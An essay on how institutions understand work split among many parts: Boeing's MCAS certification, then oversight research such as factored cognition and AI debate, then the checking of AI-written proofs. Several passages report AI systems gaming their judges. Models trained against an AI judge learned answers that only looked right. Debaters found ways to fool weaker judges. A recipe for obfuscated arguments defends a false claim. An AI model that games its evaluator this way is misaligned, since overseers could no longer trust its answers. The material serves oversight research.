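| FAA training specialists | What the draft manuals contained | Enough about MCAS to judge what training pilots needed |
| Airline pilots | How to deal with a runaway stabiliser | In most cases, that MCAS existed |

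Boeing wrote many of its documents for the MAX by revising those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several, and no assessment covered the function as a whole. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and the summary left out the detailed assumptions behind the analysis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, the agency would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document in the certification process, on MCAS's unusual use of the stabiliser. The team thought this paper would likely have identified the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column.

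Some people at Boeing also had reasons not to draw attention to MCAS. According to the House Committee, employees worried in 2013 that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older function called speed trim. On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, saying it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", and the FAA agreed.

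Boeing told the committee that it had never hidden MCAS, and that it had repeatedly described the system to regulators and customers, using its name and saying it was new. That may be true, but people could know about MCAS without knowing that a single sensor could activate it. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. A jury later acquitted the only one of the two who stood trial.

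Better meetings or clearer documents would have helped Boeing and the FAA only if people had been willing to tell one another what they knew, as the mechanics in Boyd's well-run garage do.

### Feeling that one understands

*Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), by the psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, may explain how a chief project engineer could approve a design without knowing such basic facts about it. Participants read about invented natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows without any source of light. Some were told that scientists had fully explained the phenomenon, and others that scientists could not yet explain it. Neither group read an explanation, but those who were told that scientists had one rated their own understanding higher.

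In a second experiment, the effect disappeared when the scientists kept their explanation secret. People seem to have counted knowledge as partly their own only if they could have accessed it. Two further experiments made other explanations for the effect less likely, such as participants guessing what the researchers wanted or inferring that the phenomenon must be easy to understand.

These experiments are only suggestive about organisations. Participants rated how well they understood something they had just heard of and had no responsibility for, and a higher rating need not lead to a worse decision. Engineers also have training and checklists that might protect them from the effect. But knowledge inside a company nearly always seems available, because a colleague has it or it is in a file. If the effect carries over to companies, people who approve designs may feel they understand more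 than they do, especially when they trust their colleagues.

Requiring a manager to explain the design can guard against this. A manager who can say what would happen if the left sensor failed has the kind of understanding that the nurse in the hospital example lacked, and one who can't will at least find that out before signing.

### Why Boeing employees act for the FAA

Boeing did much of the certification itself, which US law allows. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA appoints a unit within a company to carry out tests, inspections and approvals on its behalf. The unit's members represent the FAA, but the company employs them.

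The main argument for delegation is that the company has most of the expertise, which is also true of AI companies and their regulators. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX And 787 Jets Safe* (2026), a post on an aviation blog, puts the number of certification engineers at the FAA at roughly 400 and the number of engineers at Boeing at 40,000 or more. The FAA could not duplicate that workforce, and engineers who had never worked on a particular aircraft might be worse at finding its faults than its designers. Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work.

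Defenders of delegation can also point to aviation's safety record. In the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported, airliners worldwide had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. This record shows that flying can be very safe in a system that relies on delegation, but not that delegation makes it safer, because pilot training, accident investigation and much else also contributed.

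The review team considered delegation acceptable if it had knowledgeable oversight. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office supervising it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of these staff were new to the job. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. The team believed the design would probably have become safer if the FAA had stayed involved.

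Delegation also made the checks less independent. The team found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA. These employees had to try to settle questions within their unit before turning to the FAA's experts. The House Committee reports that one of them was among those who raised concerns about MCAS inside Boeing. That employee did not pass the concerns on to the FAA, and no rule specifically required it.

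### What changed, and where delegation stands

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column. An independent board of safety, systems and flight-test experts evaluated the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). Pilots must also train for the MAX in a simulator.

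In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical new design feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond. It must also approve each employee who joins a company's certification unit. These rules address much of what went wrong, but someone at the FAA still has to understand what the company discloses.

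The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a newly built aircraft is safe to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In 2023, officials tried to return this power to Boeing. According to View from the Wing, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the officials had used no objective criteria and had based the 787 decision on only three inspections. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, which stopped the plan.

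The second attempt was based on better evidence. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks, so each examined aircraft from the same production lines. The FAA (2026) announced in July that after eight months the two had made comparable findings about production quality. Boeing has issued all the certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft since 20 July. Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing results, so they may have been more careful than usual, but the FAA says it will continue its own inspections and audits.

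An airworthiness certificate concerns whether a finished aircraft matches its approved design. That design had MCAS relying on one sensor, so an inspector from Boeing or the FAA could have made no mistakes and still passed the aircraft.

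## Dividing one problem among people who each see a part

The specialists who worked on the 737 MAX had years of training and many chances to talk to one another. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have tested a much more extreme way of dividing work, called factored cognition. People split a hard question into pieces so small that someone with only a few minutes can answer each one without knowing the original question.

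Ought, a non-profit that ran many of the early experiments, gives a simple example in its progress report *What we do and why* (2019). The question is how many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog. One person can work out the frog's volume, another the volume of one of its cells, and a third can divide the first number by the second. The third person doesn't need to know that the numbers are about a frog.

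The pieces are small partly because researchers hoped to train AI systems on them, and thousands of examples are easy to collect when each takes a person ten minutes but not when each takes ten years. Small pieces should also be easier to check. If an ordinary person could judge every step of an AI system's work, an institution could oversee it without employing anyone as capable as the system.

Choosing how to divide the problem is harder than it looks. In the hospital example, separate questions about the antibiotic and the warfarin would both get reassuring answers, so somebody has to think to ask whether the two drugs interact.

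### Christiano's tree of copies

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described an idealised version of this process and named it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In this version, a man called Hugh gets a question and can put other questions to a machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies. If Hugh and each copy ask ten questions, there are a million copies six levels down.

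Nobody could build this exactly. Christiano offered it as a precise stand-in for what a person would conclude after an enormous amount of careful thought, and as a target for training. Developers would train an AI system to imitate a person working with several AI assistants, replace the assistants with the new system, and repeat. The system might become much more capable while a person could still do each part of its work.

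No one yet knows whether such a tree could match the most capable AI systems trained in other ways. The tree also lacks the mix of backgrounds found among a hospital's staff, because every member is a copy of Hugh and shares his blind spots.

### Ten minutes each

Ought (2018) ran a programming relay to see how people would divide up problems in practice. From September to November 2018, programmers worked one after another on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require some code. One puzzle asked how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed a shared document of notes and the unfinished program to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work.

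The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. They spread this time unevenly, and only 25 of the problems had more than five players. Ought didn't make a proper comparison by giving the same problems to people working alone. It concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person working alone. The project's leader later said it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

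The players' difficulties are more informative than the success rate. One player remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes reading for the whole ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a job that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Some players began labelling their notes to show later players what they could skip.

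Players found it harder to hand over mistakes than jobs. The 41 players in the longest relay made substantial progress but never noticed a one-line error in the code. Finding such an error usually requires understanding both the problem and the program, which is difficult in ten minutes.

The relay resembles an institution whose entire staff is replaced every ten minutes, so its results don't carry over directly to a laboratory where people stay for years. Players could also read the original problem, so the experiment limited their time more than it limited what they could see. Still, it suggests that written notes are a poor substitute for a colleague who remembers why the work was done that way.

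### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019 Ought switched from dividing up the work to dividing up the checking. Checking is often easier. Verifying a Sudoku solution, for example, takes much less time than solving the puzzle. Ought had also found that splitting any interesting task into small jobs meant creating an enormous number of jobs.

In the new experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to trick the judge, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question got two competing answers, and a new judge chose between them in the same way.

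Ought reported that it had not yet shown this to work reliably. Participants made careless mistakes, and the good strategies for asking questions that Ought had hoped would develop by themselves did not. One question was still unanswered after more than two months, although 22 people had worked on 195 separate assignments. Ought then tried having the two experts agree on a single line of questioning.

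A simpler experiment by Ought (2020) was able to measure accuracy. It used 49 claims about film reviews, 24 true and 25 false. For each claim, an expert who had read the review wrote a short argument from smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert chose quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. A claim passed only if all its steps did.

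When the judges saw a claim without evidence, they did no better than chance. With the longest arguments, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, and was right 69 percent of the time. However, Ought chose the passing mark and the way of combining judges' ratings after seeing the data. With a middling choice of both, accuracy was 59 percent. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

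Under that middling choice, nine false claims got through, and in eight of them judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the argument connected that excitement to its politics. The opposing expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and there was no passage to quote. Ought proposed letting the opposing expert explain the problem in words, which would probably help in cases like this.

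### Debate

Another approach is to have one AI system look for faults in another's work. *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a weaker judge, such as a person, decides which one wins. The judge only needs to examine the step that decides the argument.

Suppose one system reports that 1,024 invoices add up to $5 million, and the other disputes this. The first has to give a subtotal for each half of the invoices. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and the second system picks a wrong one. The first then gives subtotals for the two halves of that half, and so on. After ten rounds the dispute is about a single invoice, which the judge can read. If the total was right, the second system will find no wrong subtotal to pick and will lose.

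The same method could work where the parts are less alike. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one system that writes a large piece of software and another that looks for bugs. Their dispute narrows from a function to a single step, and then to which version of a library the software will run on. A person can look that up without understanding the software.

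In theory, debate lets a judge with limited time settle questions whose full arguments would be far too long to read. The 2018 proposal included a proof of this. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always work out which subtotal is wrong.

A talk on this research, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, expresses the hope that whenever people rely on an AI system's answer, the answer will be based on something a human fully understood. But the judge fully understands only one invoice. The judge may have good reason to accept the total and still not know why the company spent so much or what would happen if it changed supplier.

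### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters tried being vague or changing what they claimed to have meant, so the researchers added rules to stop them. One rule let a debater cross-examine an opponent's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. If the teammate understood the statement differently from the opponent, the difference showed that the statement was ambiguous.

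They found no rule that could deal with what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can say which step is flawed.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime, though finding its factors might take longer than anyone could wait. A dishonest debater can therefore claim that such a number is prime because it has no factors below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these reasons is false, but might have to factor the number to say which.

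Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could see that searching for factors is much harder than running the test. Their physics debates contained subtler cases, which they could not tell apart from honest arguments. They also give a general recipe. Suppose a debater wants to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe. The debater picks a related claim that is about as likely to be true as false, for instance that most of the load falls on the northern cables, and asserts two things:

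1. Most of the load falls on the northern cables.
2. If most of the load falls on the northern cables, the bridge is safe.

If the load falls elsewhere, the first statement is false. If it does fall there, the second is false, because the bridge isn't safe. So exactly one statement is false, but anyone who doesn't know where the load falls can't tell which. The debater can then defend each statement in the same way, with a new uncertain claim. After ten rounds of this, only one of 1,024 statements is false.

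A judge who checks steps at random will probably miss it. With one flaw in 1,000 steps, 20 checks find it 2 percent of the time, and the judge would have to check 500 steps for an even chance. Arguments that fail only if many steps are wrong are much easier to test:

| Flawed steps among 1,000 | Chance that 20 random checks find one | Chance that 100 random checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
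| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 100 | 88% | More than 99.9% |

Asking how likely each step is to be right doesn't help much either. If 1,000 independent steps are each 99.9 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37 percent (0.999^1,000). To be 99 percent sure of the whole argument, a judge would need to be about 99.999 percent sure of every step. People are rarely that sure of anything, and they aren't good at telling 99.9 percent confidence from 99.999 percent.

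EleutherAI, a research group, saw errors build up like this when GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, did nested arithmetic one step at a time. It got 66 percent of problems right with one level of nesting, 39 percent with two and 17 percent with three. Dividing the work still helped, since GPT-3 got only 15, 4 and 2 percent right when it answered in one go. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in arithmetic, but even small error rates add up over longer chains.

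The judge's task is hard partly because honest arguments can be just as long as dishonest ones, and a dishonest opponent can always reply that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Two of Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments already had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

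Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument of this kind only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. Hales's proof was hard to trust by this standard, because its referees checked only a sample of its claims and one bad step elsewhere could have invalidated it. The referees did use expert judgement to choose which claims to check, which is better than choosing at random.

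If the argument is short enough, an honest debater could write it all out for someone to check line by line. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why it may not be. An AI system might reach its answer through a fairly short computation that only another AI system could judge, while the version a person could follow would be too long to produce.

Human experts have a similar problem. Their confidence is often justified by the hundreds of cases they have seen, rather than by reasoning from premises a layperson would accept. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts can be justified in being 90 percent confident much more often than they can write down an argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson. A physicist in a debate might sense that the opponent's approach will get messy but be unable to prove it to the judge. Dividing an argument into steps therefore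 lets people check only the knowledge that someone can put into steps.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of obfuscated arguments by no longer requiring the honest side to find the flaw. In their prover-estimator debate, one AI system, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until the last round, when a human judgement decides the outcome.

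Suppose the prover gives a false argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The estimator can judge the conclusion false and still assign each step a 99.9 percent chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because the estimator also judges that exactly one step is false. The prover has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong. If it picks steps at random and says 99.9 percent is too low, it gains nothing on average, because it earns 0.001 points for each of the 999 true steps and loses 0.999 points for the false one.

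The real protocol would divide such a long argument in stages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator, with computing power comparable to the prover's, can always find probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, tell from the truth. So a prover cannot win by confusing both sides.

The drawback is that an honest prover may also lose. Even if all 1,000 steps are true, the estimator can assign each a probability of 99.9 percent and judge the conclusion false. The prover can correctly object that a step's probability is too low, but gains almost nothing because the error is so small. To guarantee that honest provers can win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to assume that the provers' arguments are stable.

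An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts lead to only small doubts about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most an *ε* probability of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a *ρε* probability of changing, where *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. In the chain of 1,000 steps, *ρ* is 1,000, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be false.

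Their example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 200 of 300 studies do. About 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the conclusion would be sure to fail only if each favourable study had at least a one-in-four chance of being wrong. Here *ρ* is only 4. The definition allows for studies that share a flaw, although someone still has to estimate how likely such a flaw is.

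Without stability, the method remains safe but becomes less useful, because it can't tell true fragile arguments from false ones and rejects both. Most mathematical proofs are fragile, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use the new protocol for claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence. Many safety arguments probably fall between these two kinds of claim. Boeing's case for MCAS, for example, used plenty of evidence, but much of it depended on pilots reacting within four seconds.

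Fragility also slows training. The number of debates needed before the systems get a useful signal grows roughly as *ρ* raised to the power of the number of rounds. For a chain of 1,024 essential steps, halved in each of ten rounds, *ρ* is 2 in every round. This gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is no better than picking steps at random.

The proof is also limited to what debaters learn to do on average, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge gets every question right. It takes human judgement as the final authority, so people's systematic mistakes would remain. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three coauthors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the repaired proof.

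It is also unclear how well the protocol works in practice. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained AI systems to play the prover and estimator on long reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. They describe this as the first complete implementation of the protocol, and report a problem with the incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Tests with weaker AI judges

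Most experiments on debate use a weaker AI model as the judge, which lets researchers run thousands of debates. They usually choose questions with known answers so they can tell when the judge is wrong. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gains from training models to debate, on questions about the content of texts. Earlier experiments with human judges also gave promising results, but their debaters were not trained this way.

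In the more recent *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of another model, the judge, as the reward. When they trained a single model without an opponent, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose briefly and then fell. The model had learned to give answers that looked right. Training with an opponent that could attack bad answers reduced this problem.

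*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* tests debate by having a debater produce several versions of its answer or argument and keep the one that does best with the judge, which requires no retraining. The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the judges were weaker models. Choosing the best of ten versions raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percent on programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. Sometimes the debaters found ways to fool the judge instead, but longer debates reduced this problem. Improving the critic along with the system that proposed answers made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit seems to come from facing any competent critic.

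A judge still has to be good enough to follow the dispute. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*When does debate help a weak judge?*, updated June 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI adviser, on problems in programming, logic and mathematics. Debate gave better results only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

In one of the pairings that benefited, the debater was Claude Opus 4.6 and the judge was Opus 4.5, the version before it. The gap in ability might be much wider for a person judging systems far beyond any expert. That person could still settle a dispute about an invoice or a library version, but if they couldn't understand the last disputed step, they would have to guess which debater to believe.

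## AI-written mathematics and the people who check it

Unlike most judges of a debate, mathematicians have a way to settle disputed steps. If an AI system writes its proof in Lean, a small program can check every step, however long the proof is. In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems, and mathematicians found out how much work the computers left for people.

Early in 2026, people still did nearly all of the checking. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

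### A proof that people could use

In May OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with unit spacing, most points have four neighbours at that distance, so there are about 2*n* pairs. Erdős found grids that do slightly better, and in 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, he thought that for any fixed *δ* above zero, the largest possible number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+*δ*) once *n* was large enough. The AI-written proof described arrangements that exceed this limit.

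Outside mathematicians checked the proof and rewrote it before OpenAI released it. TensorFeed reports that Fields Medal winner Tim Gowers and Princeton's Will Sawin verified the result, and that Sawin then showed *δ* could be 0.014. *Erdos Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by MIRI, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, quotes a verdict that the proof deserved acceptance "without any hesitation".

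Improve the News' *OpenAI Reportedly Cracks 80-Year-Old Math Conjecture* reports one criticism, that mathematicians had to extract the proof from a long, messy transcript and write it up themselves. That is a fair point about how much the model did alone. But the rewriting probably helped people understand the proof, since it is hard to write out an argument clearly without following it.

Other mathematicians soon used the result. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five papers that followed from it, including one by Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov showing that another well-known conjecture, about sums and products, is false for real numbers. On the account of grasping that Boyd discusses, someone who understands an explanation can reason the same way in a similar case. The five papers are good evidence of such understanding, although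 the mathematicians may have had help from AI too.

*Ten advances* also presented ten new results, which fill 249 pages according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI's staff used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each. The company said it took responsibility for their correctness. According to Scientific American, experts who read the pages closely found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, a fault that Lean cannot detect.

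### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it thought significant enough. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service at the time.

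Checking the manuscripts by the usual method would take people much longer. If two referees each spent two full-time weeks on every manuscript, the total would be 2,888 person-weeks, or about 60 working years. Related manuscripts might go faster, but some long technical papers take years to review.

OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data, not finished papers, and warned that those without a Lean proof might contain mistakes. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A sign error also invalidated Geoffrey Chang's five papers on protein structures.

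OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying assumptions and fixing an outdated citation. Reports disagree about who noticed the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae says outside experts found the sign error.

An Infobae report dated 29 November still gives three withdrawals and the same 42 percent, but it mostly describes the first days after the release and may omit later corrections. The three withdrawn manuscripts and the 14 revised ones make up 2.4 percent of the total. This is not an error rate, because nobody had read most of the others closely enough to find their errors.

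Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, went through 30 manuscripts in his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. He warned that mathematicians would need time to accept the results. His small sample may not be typical, but it suggests that computers may have checked almost nothing in some fields, even though the average is 42 percent. It also shows that an expert has to do a lot of sorting before checking anything. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

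Even experts could not understand some of the papers. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague had looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited earlier work more carefully than before.

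Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about the results, and its answer described at least one of the famous ones as a "serious hallucination". That judgement may have been right, but Kim and colleagues found that AI judges tend to underrate models more accurate than themselves, so a weaker model's negative judgement is poor evidence of whether a result is correct.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI released figures on how many problems it tried, but a list of failures would give outsiders something like the track record that Goldman advises novices to use. The list would be most useful if it included proofs that looked right but turned out to be wrong.

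Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first. This would probably have prevented the embarrassment of the first day. Referees could also have started with papers whose main claims were more likely to be correct, though those papers would have been no easier to read.

Many mathematicians were still thrilled. One manuscript contains a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told Roberts in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that a human who proved the 7/8 result would get an instant Fields Medal. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics. Enthusiasts can also reasonably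 argue that many badly written results, most of them true, are worth far more to mathematics than none.

### A Lean proof that doesn't match its paper

A month before that release, on 8 September, OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. According to OpenAI's proof, it doesn't, because a solution to the equations can "blow up" in a finite time. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reported that the model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Hales and his colleagues had taken eleven years to formalise the proof of Kepler's conjecture.

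OpenAI published both a written paper and a Lean proof, and described the Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's results. Does that mean the computer has checked the paper? Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that it doesn't. They start with a small example that anyone can follow. The claim is that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true. A faulty proof might say that *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and that neither factor can be negative. At *x* = 0, however, this product is −1, while *p*(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

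They gave the faulty proof to ChatGPT and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead returned a correct proof that used the right factors. Lean rightly accepted it, but the original proof was still wrong.

The way AI systems usually translate proofs makes this likely. A person supplies a formal statement of the theorem and a written proof. The system drafts a Lean proof, tests it, and revises it until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't check whether the final proof follows the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

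Bastounis and colleagues then compared two steps of the Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code. The simpler one, an estimate in Lemma 8.6, gives the smoothness an equation's input function must have to control the solution, which may be rougher than the input. In the paper, bounding *m* derivatives of the solution requires bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The Lean version requires bounds on *m* + 5, so its result is weaker.

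The extra derivative comes from a choice in the Lean proof. Both versions break the input into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers *k*, with larger values of |*k*| for finer waves. Solving the equation can magnify a wave by a factor of about |*k*|, and compensating for this uses one derivative. The sizes of all the waves must then add up to a finite total. In two dimensions it is enough for them to shrink like 1/|*k*|³, which uses three more derivatives and gives the paper's total of four. The Lean proof makes them shrink like 1/|*k*|⁴, faster than necessary, which uses four more derivatives and gives a total of five.

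Their other example comes from a part of the paper showing that two solutions must be the same. One step bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The paper's bound depends on a single measure of how far apart the two solutions are, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply their difference varies from place to place. The two arguments divide up the same integral differently and use different inequalities, so the bounds are hard to compare. The Lean bound is better in one respect, since it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

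None of this shows that the theorem is false or that the paper contains a mistake. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Anders Hansen of Cambridge says in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* that he thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

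If that is right, people will mostly read the proof that Lean did not check. A mathematician might then use the four-derivative estimate in a new paper, wrongly believing that Lean had confirmed it.

Finding the mismatches took both people and AI. The researchers told GPT-6 Astra, a model from the same company, that they were worried about a particular passage, and it described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. Because the prompt suggested a fault, the model might have invented one, so they also compared the paper with the code by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming. An AI system can help find errors even in a related system's work, as long as a person can confirm what it reports.

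Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating every possible mathematical text into formal language is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in all cases. This is because turning an ambiguous text into exact statements can depend on mathematical questions that are themselves hard to settle. The theorem rules out a perfect general translator, but we can learn little from it about any particular paper, so the two mismatches seem more important to me.

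*Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), a later paper on a related fluid problem, avoids misleading readers by stating where its Lean proofs use a different argument from its written ones. It states that Lean has verified its three main theorems but not every intermediate estimate, and it identifies a section that the Lean code doesn't cover, so readers know which parts still depend on human checking. The text also corrects the errors and adds the missing conditions that formalising exposed.

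### A proof its checkers don't claim to understand

On 26 October OpenAI announced results on three more famous problems. It released what the model had written for two of them. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The theory's predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had proved that it makes sense mathematically without approximations. Proving this is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's proof does not address the second half, known as the mass gap, which is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles.

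This time OpenAI kept the 1,147-page written proof private and asked five outside physicists to decide what to do with it. The physicists said they wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint reports that they had checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the official problem. They published the code but not the written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand".

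The physicists checked that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which Lean cannot check. If the definition left out one condition, a trivial theory in which particles never interact might satisfy it. Physicists are well placed to notice such a gap. If they read the statement correctly and Lean's checker works, the theorem is true even if nobody can follow the proof.

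OpenAI chose the committee, so an outsider might want a second opinion. Because the code is published, other specialists can give one by reading the formal statement and running the checker again. They can't yet do the same for the written proof, and after the Navier–Stokes episode they have no reason to assume that it contains the argument in the code.

The groups that examined these results checked quite different things:

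| Result | Who checked it | What they checked | What that left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Gowers and Sawin | The proof itself | Little, and others soon built on it |
| Navier–Stokes | Bastounis and colleagues | Whether two steps in the paper match the Lean code | Whether the written proof is correct |
| Yang–Mills existence | Five physicists | Whether the Lean code addresses the official problem | Whether the written proof is correct, and what people can learn from it |

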